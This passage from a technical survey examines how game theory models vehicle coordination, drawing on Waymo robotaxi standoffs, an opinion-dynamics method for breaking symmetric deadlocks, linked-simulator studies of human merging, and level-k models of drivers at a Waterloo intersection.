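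Two more jams from 2024 involved obstacles. Zhou (2025) reports in *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* that on 16 April six Waymos stopped at a highway on-ramp in San Francisco, and human drivers had to move traffic cones to get past them. The cones may have stopped the Waymos too, but that is a guess.

That autumn, an Amazon delivery truck stopped in the middle of a San Francisco street and two Waymos stopped behind it, according to Underscore SF's *A New Very San Francisco Phrase Just Dropped*. Two more coming the other way also stopped, one behind the other. Al-Sibai's *Group of Waymos Get Confused, Clog Up San Francisco Street* describes a bystander's video in which one of the Waymos eventually gets through. The two cars facing each other may have needed the same space beside the truck, which would make this a real Go/Yield game, or they may have been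 waiting for the truck to leave.

The best-known standoff took place on 6 December 2025, in a hilly part of San Francisco. Conrad describes one Waymo pointing uphill, another stuck partway through a three-point turn, and a third that could not get down the hill past them. According to Waymo's statement in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, two cars made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn on a dead-end street. Both were empty. Zhou reports that Waymo staff drove them back to the depot manually.

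The video begins after the contact, so it shows two cars that had touched and stopped, not two cars each waiting for the other to move. InsideEVs' *Causing “Waymo” Problems Than Necessary!* explains that a Waymo comes to a controlled stop when it detects an abnormal force. Remote staff then review its sensor data and can suggest a route, but they cannot drive it, so Waymo may have to send someone to the car. KGO-TV's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports only that the third car appeared to have stopped when it sensed the others, an inference from the video.

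Nobody outside Waymo knows why the two cars touched. If each car predicted that the other would stay still, the contact was an equilibrium mismatch. One of them may also have misestimated a distance. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San José State University, told Zhou that automated cars follow rigid rules and can hesitate when several of them meet, but this is his opinion, not a finding about the accident.

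Two weeks later, a power cut in San Francisco put many traffic lights out. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymos stopped at intersections, some of them in the middle. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The company's explanation for the delays, quoted in *Here's Why Waymo's Robotaxis Freaked Out During The San Francisco Outage* (Dnistran, 2025), was that the cars sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and the outage produced so many requests that a backlog built up.

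The cars had a rule for who goes first. At a four-way stop in the United States, the first car to arrive goes first, and if two arrive together, the one on the left yields to the one on its right. If four cars arrive together, each has a car on its right, so the rule gives none of them priority. Waymo's account doesn't mention such ties.

In November 2026, a Tesla Cybercab and two Waymos got into a standoff in Austin. The Cybercab's passenger said that one Waymo had turned into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with it while the other pulled up behind, leaving it no room to back up. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) includes the passenger's photographs. If the passenger's account is right, it was clear which cars should yield, because only the Waymos could make room.

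The closest match to mutual waiting is a standoff in Miami Beach. ABC News' *Waymos locked in standoff after self-driving cars struggle to turn at intersection* (2026), a 21-second clip published on 8 August 2026, shows two Waymos blocking each other from turning. Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* describes both cars standing still while traffic builds up, until one turns right and ends the standoff. Neither report mentions a truck, cone or collision. However, the clip is too short to show what each car was waiting for, and Waymo had not responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

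### Why identical cars choose alike

Suppose A and B in the Go/Yield merge run the same program and are in mirrored positions, with the same speed and the same distance to the gap. Both programs receive the same input, so they give the same output. Either both cars go and get −20 each, or both yield and get 0 each. In both of the game's pure equilibria, one car goes and the other yields, so the cars can't reach either one, even with better payoffs or a faster solver.

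Anticipation does not help if both cars use the same forecasting rule, because mirrored cars then stop and start together.

A longer memory slows this cycle but doesn't end it. Suppose that the cars choose every half second and that a simultaneous start is a near miss that still counts as −20. Each car uses how often the other has gone so far to estimate the chance that the other will go next, and it goes if that estimate is below 1/8, its limit from the payoff table.

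1. In step 1, both cars wait. The estimate is now 0.
2. In step 2, both go. The estimate jumps to 1/2, so both wait.
3. After nine steps the estimate has fallen to 1/9, and both go again in step 10.
4. The same thing happens in steps 18, 26 and so on.

Each car goes in one step out of eight, as often as in the mixed equilibrium, and its forecast of how often the other goes becomes correct. But the cars always go in the same step, so they average −2.5 per step instead of the mixed equilibrium's 1/8.

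Cars could break the symmetry by each drawing their own random numbers. If each goes with probability 1/8 in every step, the wait lasts about two seconds on average, but one wait in 15 ends with both cars going. Cutting this to one in 1,000 would require a probability of 0.2% per step and lengthen the average wait to about two minutes. The trade-off is less severe for real cars because they can stop again after a simultaneous start. Qi and colleagues still object that random disturbances don't guarantee an end to a deadlock and may be unsafe.

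A company could also number its cars and let the lower number go first. This works only if the cars can identify each other, for instance by radio, and it doesn't settle who goes first when one of them meets another company's car. Selection rules fixed in advance can also fail between companies, since both may have programmed their cars to claim priority.

In real traffic, two cars are almost never exactly level. But a rule such as "go if you are clearly ahead" ignores small differences, and a rule that responds to every small difference depends on measurements that the two cars may not share. Qi and colleagues' method starts from small differences, which the cars' reactions to each other enlarge before either car commits.

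### An unstable neutral state

Their simplest example has two robots standing midway between two charging bays, each with room for one robot. No fixed rule based on the robots' positions can send identical robots to different bays. The rule "take the bay that the other robot doesn't take" would, because both robots can satisfy it only by ending up in different bays. But each robot would have to see the other's choice before making its own.

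To get around this, each robot or car keeps an opinion, a number z that measures how strongly it leans towards one of two roles. In a merge, a positive opinion can stand for going first, a negative one for giving way, and zero for undecided. The opinion changes continuously, and each car's opinion reacts to the other's. When the two roles must be opposite, car i's opinion follows this equation, where j is the other car:

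dzᵢ/dt = −d zᵢ + ρ tanh(ν zᵢ − β zⱼ + bᵢ)

- The term −d zᵢ pulls the opinion back towards undecided.
- The numbers ν and β set how much weight a car gives to its own leaning and to the other car's.
- The bias bᵢ is a preference that the car has from the start.
- The function tanh keeps its result between −1 and 1, so opinions cannot grow without limit.
- The attention ρ sets how strongly the car responds to all this.

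If neither car has a bias and both weights have the same value, κ, the equations for the two cars are:

dz₁/dt = −d z₁ + ρ tanh(κ(z₁ − z₂))

dz₂/dt = −d z₂ + ρ tanh(κ(z₂ − z₁))

Adding the equations shows why the cars end up in opposite roles. The two tanh terms cancel, so the sum z₁ + z₂ shrinks steadily to zero. Subtracting them shows whether the cars take roles at all. For small opinions tanh(x) is nearly x, so the difference z₁ − z₂ changes at a rate of (2κρ − d) times its current size. It grows if

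ρ > ρ* = d/(2κ)

and dies out if ρ is below this threshold. Above the threshold, the undecided state is unstable, like a pencil standing on its tip, and the slightest difference pushes the opinions apart until they settle at opposite values.

Qi and colleagues illustrate this with d, ρ and κ all equal to 3, which puts the threshold at 0.5 and the attention at six times that. If one car starts with an opinion of 0.01 and the other is exactly neutral, the equations give:

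| Time | Car 1's opinion | Car 2's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | −0.59 |
| 1.0 | 0.91 | −0.91 |

The opinions settle at almost exactly 1 and −1, although the cars differed only slightly at the start. If the cars start with exactly equal opinions and nothing disturbs them, the opinions stay equal and neither car takes a role. The guarantee therefore holds for almost every starting point, and noise would normally create a difference between the cars in the remaining cases.

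### From opinions to driving

The equation uses the other car's opinion, which a car can't read without a radio link, so it has to estimate that opinion from the other car's motion. In the main test, two cars meet in a narrow street where one must pull into a side path to let the other through. The method works as follows:

1. Before the encounter, a program divides the area into a 3 × 3 grid. Each car can move forward, back, left or right, or wait. A car gains 20 points for reaching its goal, loses 1 point per step and loses 100 for a collision.
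2. For every situation on the grid, the program finds all the pure Nash equilibria and keeps them all. Where a solver would normally pick one to calculate how good a situation is, this program averages over them, so it favours neither car.
3. If the current situation has one equilibrium, each car plays its part in it. If there are two, the program sorts each car's actions into two groups, one per equilibrium.
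4. Each car compares the direction in which the other is moving with the directions of that car's possible actions. A car that is nearly at rest counts as waiting. The result is an estimate of the other car's opinion.
5. Each car puts this estimate into its own opinion equation in place of the other car's opinion.
6. When the opinion has settled, its sign decides which equilibrium the car acts on. The car drives accordingly, and its motion shows the other car which way it leans. Then the method returns to step 3.

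Step 6 requires the opinions to settle faster than the traffic situation changes. The estimate in step 4 can be briefly wrong without lasting harm, because the opinions move towards one of the two stable outcomes and stay there.

The method can also handle a continuous choice, such as speed in a merge. Suppose two cars are each 50 metres from the merge point, can drive at 5 to 15 m/s, and must be at least 10 metres apart when the following car gets there. The car that goes first must drive at least 1.2 times as fast as the other. The program splits the speeds into two halves at 10 m/s. If the other car's speed is in the slow half, any speed of 12 m/s or more is fast enough to merge ahead of it. If it is in the fast half, any speed up to 8.3 m/s is slow enough to merge behind. So each car needs to know only which half the other's speed is in, and it then chooses the safe speed closest to the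 one it prefers.

### How often the cars found compatible roles

In the narrow street, Qi and colleagues compared their method with cars that always act on one equilibrium and with cars that follow a priority rule, which lets the car closer to the contested space go first. Equilibria A and B differ in which car gives way. The table shows the percentage of successful encounters in 100 simulated runs of each pairing.

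| Car 1 uses | Car 2: equilibrium A | Car 2: equilibrium B | Car 2: priority rule | Car 2: opinion method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium A | 100 | 0 | 52 | 100 |
| Equilibrium B | 0 | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| Priority rule | 48 | 51 | 76 | 100 |
| Opinion method | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Cars committed to different equilibria failed every time, as expected from the definition of a mismatch. The priority rule did little better than chance against a committed car, because it does not depend on what the other car is doing. Even when both cars followed the rule, they failed in 24% of runs. Qi and colleagues attribute these failures to encounters in which the cars were almost equally close, so that noise and delay led them to disagree about which was closer. If the true difference in distance equals one standard deviation of the measurement error, and the cars' errors are independent and normally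 distributed, each car judges correctly 84% of the time and the two disagree in 27% of encounters.

The opinion method succeeded in every run, and only one of the two cars had to use it. Needing only one car is its main advantage over a convention, which both cars must follow. Still, 100 successes in 100 runs of a pairing are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. If the seven pairings that include the method are equally difficult, their 700 successes lower that limit to about 0.4%.

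In the merging test, Qi and colleagues ran 100 trials against cars that held a random fixed speed and 100 against cars that used the opinion method with a random bias. Every merge was safe. In another run, the other car kept switching between high and low speed, and the car using the method adjusted each time. The simulated cars could change speed instantly, which makes reversing a decision late much easier than it would be on a road.

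In another test, two robot arms had to sort cubes across a shared table. The arms finished the task in 3 of 20 trials when they ignored each other, in 11 when one arm always had priority, and in all 20 with the opinion method. With fixed priority, the task stalled whenever something delayed the leading arm, because the other kept waiting for it. A robotaxi that always yielded to a stalled car would have the same problem.

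Finally, ten cars with different starts and goals drove through a simulated area like a dense neighbourhood or parking lot, with corners, an intersection and a one-lane bridge. All ten reached their goals without a collision or deadlock. However, this was a single run, and Qi and colleagues assumed that each car would meet at most one other car at a time.

### How much the random biases helped

The tests are less convincing about identical cars than the 100% result for two cars with the same method suggests, because the two cars already differed slightly. In the narrow street, each car drew its own random bias before the encounter, and in the merging trials the other car's bias was random. This isn't a flaw in the method, since a company could easily have each car draw a random number.

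The merging version may need this help because it estimates the other car's opinion only from whether that car's recent speed is above or below the midpoint. Two identical cars that both start above the midpoint would both slow down, and could keep alternating together, as they do with simple anticipation, until a small difference in timing separates them. The narrow-street version uses a graded estimate, which should respond to small differences sooner.

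Strong biases cause a different problem by making both cars go. In the example with d, ρ and κ equal to 3, if both cars start undecided with a bias of 2 towards going first, both opinions settle at about 0.96 and both cars go. With these values, the equation gives two equally biased cars opposite roles only if the bias is below about 1.5. The proof that opinions settle in opposite roles assumes no bias. A manufacturer that gave its cars a strong bias towards going first would therefore bring back the collision between two leaders, even if every car ran the opinion method.

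### What the two cars must still share

The method doesn't need messages or an agreed order of priority, but it does assume that each car knows the other's goal. That is plausible for two cars in one fleet, whose company knows every destination. A car from another company would have to guess the goal from turn signals and motion, and could guess wrong.

Both cars must also use the same set of acceptable outcomes, divide it into the same two groups, and pair each action with the same response. Qi and colleagues treat all this as common knowledge and compare it to the traffic conventions that drivers learn from experience. Cars from two companies could easily differ on these points. If car A's program counts "B reverses into the side path" as acceptable, but B is programmed never to reverse on a public road, A may wait for a move that B will not make.

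The method also requires the other car to be willing, at every moment, to play its part in one of the acceptable outcomes. This rules out a car that has stopped after a collision, a car waiting for remote staff to answer, and a car obeying a light stuck on red. The method would not have helped in Houston, and it could not have freed the two Waymos that had already touched in San Francisco. It might have ended the Miami Beach standoff sooner, if the two cars were in fact waiting for each other.

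The analysis also covers only two cars choosing between two roles. The pairing rule fails with three cars, because if A and B take opposite roles, C must take the same role as one of them. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their equation doesn't guarantee compatible roles for more than two cars, and they leave open how to handle a choice among three or more related options, such as passing first, second or third. The jams behind the delivery truck and on the dead-end street each involved at least three Waymos.

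## How people settle who goes first

Kita (1999) introduced the first game-theoretic model of human merging in *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section*. Earlier studies had considered only how traffic on the main road affects the merging car. Kita pointed out that drivers on the main road often make way by changing lanes, so each driver influences the other. In Kita's game, both drivers predict what the other will do and choose their own best action. *Game theoretical analysis of interaction between merging and through cars at on-ramps*, another account of the work, adds that the drivers can randomize. Kita checked the model against video of an on-ramp.

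Video of traffic shows where cars went, but a simulator with two human drivers also lets researchers record what the drivers do with the pedals and choose the cars' starting speeds and positions.

### Two people merging in linked simulators

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, had nine pairs of people merge 110 times per pair. Each pair sat in the same room, but a screen hid them from each other and they wore headphones playing music, so they could communicate only through the motion of their cars. Each person saw the road from above on a monitor and controlled only an accelerator and a brake.

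The track had three stretches of 50 metres. In the first, a tunnel, the cars drove at fixed speeds and the participants could only watch. They gained control once both cars had left the tunnel, about five seconds before the lanes joined. In some trials both cars started at 10 m/s (36 km/h), and in others one started at 10.4 m/s and the other at 9.6 m/s.

The researchers also varied the projected lead, which is how far ahead one car would be at the merge point if both kept their speed. It was 0, 2 or 4 metres. The cars were 4.5 metres long, so they would have collided in every trial if neither driver had reacted. Each pair of drivers did each of the 11 combinations of speed and lead ten times, for 990 trials in all.

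Drivers were told to keep their starting speed but avoid a collision, and neither car had the right of way. The steering wheel vibrated when a driver strayed from that speed. A collision stopped the simulation for 20 seconds, which was longer than a trial.

The drivers collided in 28 trials, or 2.8%. The most collisions, 5 in 90 trials, came when neither car had an advantage. In the other trials, the starting positions and speeds largely determined who went first. The table describes each situation from the point of view of the driver with the advantage. The lead on gaining control can be calculated from the speeds and the projected lead.

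| Projected lead at the merge point | Speed compared with the other car | Lead on gaining control | How often this driver went first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 0.8 m/s slower | about 8 m | Always |
| 2 m | 0.8 m/s slower | about 6 m | Always, except in one trial |
| 4 m | Same | 4 m | Always |
| None | 0.8 m/s slower | about 4 m | In a large majority of trials |
| 4 m | 0.8 m/s faster | None | In a large majority of trials |
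| None | Same | None | In about half of trials |

Siebinga and colleagues fitted a formula to these results. Let h be a driver's projected lead in metres and v the driver's speed advantage in metres per second. Leaving out a small bias towards one side, the formula is

log odds of going first = 1.15h − 3.41v

The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of going first and the chance of going second. A driver with a projected lead of 4 metres and no speed advantage goes first 99% of the time. A driver who is 0.8 m/s faster but has no projected lead goes first 6% of the time.

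Speed counts against a driver in this formula because, as Siebinga and colleagues explain, a faster car can only arrive at the same moment as a slower one if it starts behind. We can rewrite the formula using x, the lead that the drivers see when they gain control. Over five seconds, a car that is v m/s faster gains 5v metres, so h = x + 5v. The log odds then become 1.15x + 2.3v, and speed helps. A driver who starts level but 0.8 m/s faster goes first about 87% of the time.

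The rewritten formula gives a speed advantage of 1 m/s the same weight as 2 metres of visible lead, although that advantage would add 5 metres of lead by the merge point. The drivers therefore behaved as if they were looking about two seconds ahead, which is within the one to three seconds that Dai and colleagues recommend for adaptiveSeek. This is only suggestive, because the experiment tested a single size of speed difference. The drivers may instead have underestimated how much faster the other car was.

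### How quickly the drivers sorted it out

The researchers also measured how long each pair took to get off a collision course. According to a second fitted formula, this took about 1.6 seconds for two cars at the same speed if neither had a lead. If one driver had a 4-metre lead, it took about 0.6 seconds when that driver went first and 2.6 seconds when the other did. Drivers therefore resolved the conflict fastest when the one ahead went first.

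Many drivers braked or accelerated as soon as they gained control, so they had already decided in the tunnel what to do. In most trials without a collision, one driver's first action was to speed up and the other's was to slow down. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that drivers shared an idea of who would go first before either could act.

The pedal data are the strongest evidence against the many game models that assume drivers continuously adjust their acceleration to maximise a payoff. If drivers did this with a penalty on the squared difference from their preferred speed, a graph of their speed would be a smooth curve. The participants instead pressed a pedal by a certain amount, held it there, and changed it only when something prompted a new decision, so their speed graphs were straight lines with sharp corners. This looks more like satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on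 a plan that is good enough and keeping it until it no longer is.

In the fitted formula, the largest bias of any pair towards one of its drivers was worth only about 1 metre of projected lead. Siebinga and colleagues therefore warn against labelling drivers "rude" or "courteous" from recorded merges, where the starting positions may explain who went first. The same warning applies to estimates of social value orientation from recorded traffic.

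However, the experiment made the order easier to settle. The researchers deliberately left out most starts near the point where the advantage passes from one driver to the other, and participants watched from above, which makes speeds easier to judge than looking through a windscreen. Each participant also faced the same partner 110 times, long enough to learn that partner's habits. The sample was small and young, with 18 people averaging 25 years old, and real merges usually have a rule about who gives way.

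### A model based on risk and communication

The same researchers developed a communication-enabled interaction model, which Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers’ behavior*, fitted to the simulator data. Each simulated driver has a plan for their own car, a belief about where the other car will be, and a limit on how much risk they accept. The model works as follows:

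1. The driver plans one constant acceleration for the next 6 seconds. The plan minimises J = Σ[(vₜ − v_d)² + aₜ²], where vₜ is the speed at time t, v_d the preferred speed and aₜ the acceleration. There is no term for collisions.
2. The driver watches the other car's position, speed and acceleration, and sees the speed with some random error.
3. The driver forms a belief about the other car's position at 24 moments over the next 6 seconds. Each belief is a probability distribution.
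4. For each moment, the driver works out the probability that the two cars would overlap. This is the perceived risk.
5. If the risk rises above the driver's upper threshold, the driver makes a new plan that brings it below 80% of a lower threshold.
6. If the risk stays below the lower threshold for 1.6 seconds, the driver plans a return to the preferred speed.

The driver keeps the same acceleration between steps 5 and 6, so the model produces the straight lines and corners of the human data.

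The belief in step 3 is centred on the position that the other car would reach if it kept up its recent average acceleration μₐ. If the car is now at position p with speed v, the centre after t seconds is

μₜ = p + vt + ½μₐt²

The spread of the belief depends on the variance of the other car's acceleration, σₐ² = (a_c/3)² + var(M). Here a_c is 1 m/s², the highest acceleration that drivers comfortably use, and var(M) is the variance of the accelerations the driver has seen from the other car in the past 4 seconds. If that car alternates between braking and accelerating, var(M) grows and the driver becomes less certain about what it will do. Half of the belief uses σₐ², and the other half uses three times that variance to allow for surprises such as emergency braking.

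Suppose both cars leave the tunnel side by side at 10 m/s and will reach the merge point in 5 seconds. With steady driving so far, σₐ is 1/3, so the standard deviation of the other car's position is ½ × 5² × 1/3, or about 4.2 metres. The cars overlap if their centres are within 4.5 metres of each other. The chance of this is 72% under the narrow half of the belief and 47% under the wide half, so the perceived risk is about 59%.

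This calculation uses the usual relation between acceleration and distance because the published formula for the spread, σₜ² = ½t²σₐ², has mismatched units and looks like a misprint. Using that formula would make the risk almost 99%, and every driver would react at once.

For the third pair in the experiment, the researchers estimated an upper risk threshold of 0.49 for the left driver and 0.63 for the right driver. At a risk of 0.59, the left driver in the model makes a new plan and the right driver does not. The real pair behaved roughly this way, with the left driver usually braking on leaving the tunnel and the right driver hardly changing speed.

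The thresholds also shift slightly with position and speed, because Siebinga and colleagues assume that the driver behind has more reason to act. At equal speed, a driver 4 metres ahead has an upper threshold only 0.012 higher than when level. The upper threshold varies much more between drivers, from 0.49 to 0.74. Rahmani and colleagues note that such variation is hard to reproduce with the simple rules that move cars in many traffic simulators.

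### How well the model matches the drivers

The researchers estimated the thresholds using only how much each driver had changed speed one second after gaining control. They then simulated all 990 trials in full, with both drivers following the model. The simulated drivers collided 29 times and the real drivers 28 times. The average gap between the cars at the merge point was 4.8 metres in the simulations and 4.5 metres in the experiment. As in the experiment, drivers were more likely to go first if they had a projected lead and less likely if they had a speed advantage, although speed had a weaker effect than it did on real drivers.

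The model matched real drivers less well in some details. In 2 of 10 trials of one pair in one condition, a simulated driver came to a complete stop, which no real driver did. The simulated driver had accelerated, then changed its plan and braked, just as the other driver was braking in response to the acceleration. On average, the simulated drivers also strayed about 0.3 m/s further from their starting speed than the real drivers did.

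The close match on collisions is limited evidence for the model, because the researchers tuned the random errors by hand to reflect the same data. The model also has 52 adjustable numbers: 36 thresholds, 6 coefficients for the shifts and 10 manual settings. The researchers did not test it on new drivers or fit a game-theoretic model to the same trials, so their results can't show that this model describes people better than an equilibrium would.

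An earlier version of the model, in *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023), had no random errors and was sensitive to small changes. When two cars were level and at the same speed, the driver who tolerated more risk went first. Raising the other driver's lower threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 reversed the order, because one attempt to find a safe plan by braking failed and the program tried accelerating instead. A detail of the search decided who went first in a symmetric conflict, much as the starting guess did in Dai and colleagues' betaNash.

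### Three objections to game theory

Siebinga and colleagues developed their approach because they think game theory describes drivers poorly. They object that it assumes rational players and leaves out communication, and that most driving games offer only a few discrete actions, such as "merge" or "yield".

#### Rationality

Game theorists can drop the assumption that players always choose the best action, as Fisac and colleagues did for the human driver in their planner. They call such a player's mistakes quantal errors. If u(a) is the expected payoff of action a, the probability of choosing it is

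P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(a′))

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. The precision λ measures how closely the player's choices follow the payoffs. Suppose A in the Go/Yield merge thinks there is a 5% chance that B will go. Going is then worth 1.85 and yielding 0.05. At λ = 0, A tosses a coin. At λ = 1, A goes 86% of the time, and at λ = 3 more than 99%.

If both players respond in this way, and each correctly estimates how likely the other is to choose each action, they are in a quantal response equilibrium. It approaches a Nash equilibrium as λ grows. But it doesn't settle who goes first, because at λ = 1 the Go/Yield merge has one quantal response equilibrium in which A goes 95% of the time and B almost never does, and another with the roles reversed.

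Arbis and Dixit (2019) used this idea to model lane changes by drivers who misperceive the situation. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) describes an earlier lane-change model in which errors shrink as the decision goes on. That model predicted lane changes recorded in the NGSIM data with 91.5% accuracy. The 2025 paper uses a neural network to learn how rational drivers are from their interaction, instead of fixing this in advance. *EvoQRE* (2026) applies quantal response equilibrium to traffic simulation and argues that people depart from perfect play because of lasting limits on how they process information, not mere mistakes.

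Quantal errors explain why a driver sometimes picks the second-best action, but not why drivers hold a pedal still for a second or more. Siebinga and colleagues point out that continuous optimisation with noise doesn't fit their data either. A game-theoretic model would fit better if its drivers solved the game only at certain moments and chose among constant accelerations.

#### Communication

Siebinga and colleagues write that players in a game know at least part of each other's payoffs and use positions and speeds only to see the current state of traffic. In their own model, drivers learn about each other's intentions from past motion. Game theory can also model this kind of learning, as Bayesian games and Peters and colleagues' strategy alignment show.

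The difference is smaller still because the simulated drivers never send a signal on purpose. Each carries out its plan, and the other observes the result. A real driver may slow down more than necessary to show the other driver that they can go. Siebinga and colleagues say their framework could include this, but the models they tested do not. "Communication" in these models means forecasting from another car's observed motion. adaptiveSeek does something similar when it simulates people on ring roads, although it has no memory of earlier motion.

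#### Discrete actions

Games can let players choose from a continuous range of actions. betaNash lets cars choose any acceleration and steering angle, and *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) describes a theoretical model in which pedestrians play a differential game, adjusting their movements continuously.

Answering one objection makes another harder to answer. Games with continuous actions are more detailed, but they usually predict smooth adjustments, which the people in the simulator did not make. A game with a few constant accelerations fits the pedal data better, though Siebinga and colleagues criticise such games for leaving out detail.

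They also say that game theory treats traffic as a competition, while their own drivers share the goal of avoiding a crash. That description fits only some games. In Kita's game and the Go/Yield merge, one driver's gain is not the other's loss, and both do badly in a collision.

### Level-k reasoning at a busy intersection

*Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2020) uses drone footage of a busy intersection in Waterloo, Canada, to compare 25 models of imperfectly rational drivers. The footage shows 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians, with 43,765 decision points.

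The researchers set up a new game each second for every car turning left or right, and each game looked 5 seconds ahead. The players were the turning car, the cars in lanes that crossed its path, and the cars just in front of those. Each driver chose a manoeuvre, such as waiting for oncoming traffic or starting the turn, and then a path to carry it out. Half of the payoff depended on respecting pedestrians' right of way, a quarter on distance to other vehicles and a quarter on progress.

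The models belong to three families.

In level-k theory, a level-0 player does not consider what the other players want. Many experimenters assume they choose at random, but Sarkar and Czarnecki thought this unrealistic for drivers. Their level-0 drivers are either hopeful, choosing the action with the best possible outcome, or cautious, choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and chooses a best response. A level-2 player chooses a best response to level-1 players, and so on. The study modeled no levels above 1 and estimated that about half of the drivers were at level 1.

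**Drivers who play an equilibrium with errors** usually choose an action that belongs to a pure Nash equilibrium. They sometimes choose other actions, but less often when those actions would lose them more payoff.

In the Go/Yield merge, the drivers of the first two families would reason like this:

| Driver | Reasoning | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0, hopeful | Going could pay 3, yielding at most 1 | Go |
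| Level 0, cautious | Going could cost 20, yielding costs nothing at worst | Yield |
| Level 1, expects a hopeful driver | The other car will go | Yield |
| Level 1, expects a cautious driver | The other car will yield | Go |

Level-k drivers can be wrong about each other. If two level-1 drivers each expect the other to be cautious, both go and collide. In an equilibrium, each driver's expectation is correct.

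The drivers in all three families make quantal errors, so the researchers could compare the models by how large the errors had to be. Overall, the equilibrium models did best. The two that fit best assumed that drivers consider the most extreme paths another car could take, as well as the most likely one. They scored −267.6 and −264.0 on the Akaike information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters (lower is better).

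The researchers then estimated the models on three-quarters of the data and used them to predict the rest, repeating this 30 times. The equilibrium models again did better than the others, except for the version in which drivers consider only one path for each of the other cars, which made the worst predictions of all 25 models. For a planner that can consider only one path per car, Sarkar and Czarnecki recommend a level-0 or level-1 model instead.

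### How the fit changes with the situation

The situation mattered much more than the choice of model. The table gives the average precision λ for the best model in each family. A driver's average loss from errors is about 1/λ, on a scale where the highest possible payoff is 1.

| Situation | Best level-0 model | Best level-1 model | Best equilibrium model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing to turn left | 23.6 | 22.4 | 27.7 |
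| Turning left | 79.3 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Turning right | 860.5 | 730.6 | 759.5 |
| Pedestrian present | 54.5 | 53.2 | 57.1 |
| Less than 10 seconds before the light turns green | 368.6 | 314.6 | 292.4 |
| Driving aggressively | 117.6 | 114.2 | 114.2 |

The best equilibrium model was about 27 times as precise for cars turning right as for cars preparing to turn left. Within any one situation, the families of models differ by less than 30%. Sarkar and Czarnecki conclude that no single model suits every situation.

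The highest values are probably weak evidence of how drivers reason. Someone halfway through a right turn, or waiting at a red light, has few sensible options, and almost any model will predict the correct one. Preparing to turn left is closer to the Go/Yield merge because the driver has to judge whether oncoming cars leave enough room. All the models did worst in that situation, and equilibrium had its clearest lead.

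But the way the researchers measured errors favored the equilibrium models. If a game has several equilibria, the error is the payoff lost compared with the equilibrium closest to the driver's action. In the Go/Yield merge, going belongs to one equilibrium and yielding to the other, so neither action counts as an error. Two drivers who both go and crash would each have an error of zero. Sarkar and Czarnecki checked that every game had at least one pure equilibrium, but they do not report how many had more than one.

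The test on new data is fairer in this respect, because if two actions both belong to an equilibrium, the model has to split its prediction between them and scores worse than a model that correctly predicts one. *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (2021), a follow-up that adds recordings from German intersections, counts how often a driver's strategy matched a model's solution. This could also favour models that allow several solutions.

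The payoffs are another weak point because the researchers chose the weights by hand. If the model assumes the wrong payoffs, a sensible decision by a driver in a hurry looks irrational. Lin and Tian describe newer studies that learn the weights from recorded driving. This helps, but researchers then estimate the payoffs and the errors from the same behaviour, which makes it harder to tell an unusual goal from a mistake.

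### Why a good fit does not show that drivers compute an equilibrium

Outcomes in the simulator usually look like equilibria. One car goes, the other follows, and neither driver would gain by switching, given what the other did. Drivers could reach this outcome by working out the game or by following a simple rule, such as "the car that is visibly ahead goes first".

If both drivers follow this rule and agree on who is ahead, neither gains by breaking it, so following it is a Nash equilibrium. Going by the visible lead then works as a convention, like right of way, and drivers only need to have learned that others follow it.

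In the trials where neither car had an advantage, the drivers must have coordinated beforehand or corrected themselves during the five seconds before the merge point. If each driver had instead chosen once, independently and with the same chance of going, as in the mixed equilibrium of the Go/Yield merge, that chance would have to be about 24% to produce the 5 collisions in 90 trials. Both drivers would then have yielded in 58% of trials, but no pair came to a standstill.

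A game in which players choose repeatedly allows for such corrections. In Sequential Chicken, two players approach the same spot and decide at each step whether to slow down. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) reports that this model can explain how pedestrians behaved towards a real automated vehicle in a controlled experiment. This finding and Khakpour and colleagues' results at intersections support using game models for prediction, but a driver who reacts to the other car's speed and position could move in much the same way without solving a game.

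Researchers could separate the explanations by changing what drivers want without changing where the cars are. Suppose both drivers know that the one slightly behind gets a bonus for not slowing down, large enough that going is best whatever the other driver does. The only equilibrium is then for the driver in front to yield. If people follow the visible lead instead, the driver in front will go and the cars will collide, or one will brake at the last moment. If only the driver behind knows about the bonus, the experiment would show how well the driver in front can read intentions from motion.

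Neither study included such a test. In the simulator, all the drivers had the same instructions and 20-second penalty, and at the intersection nobody knew what the drivers wanted.
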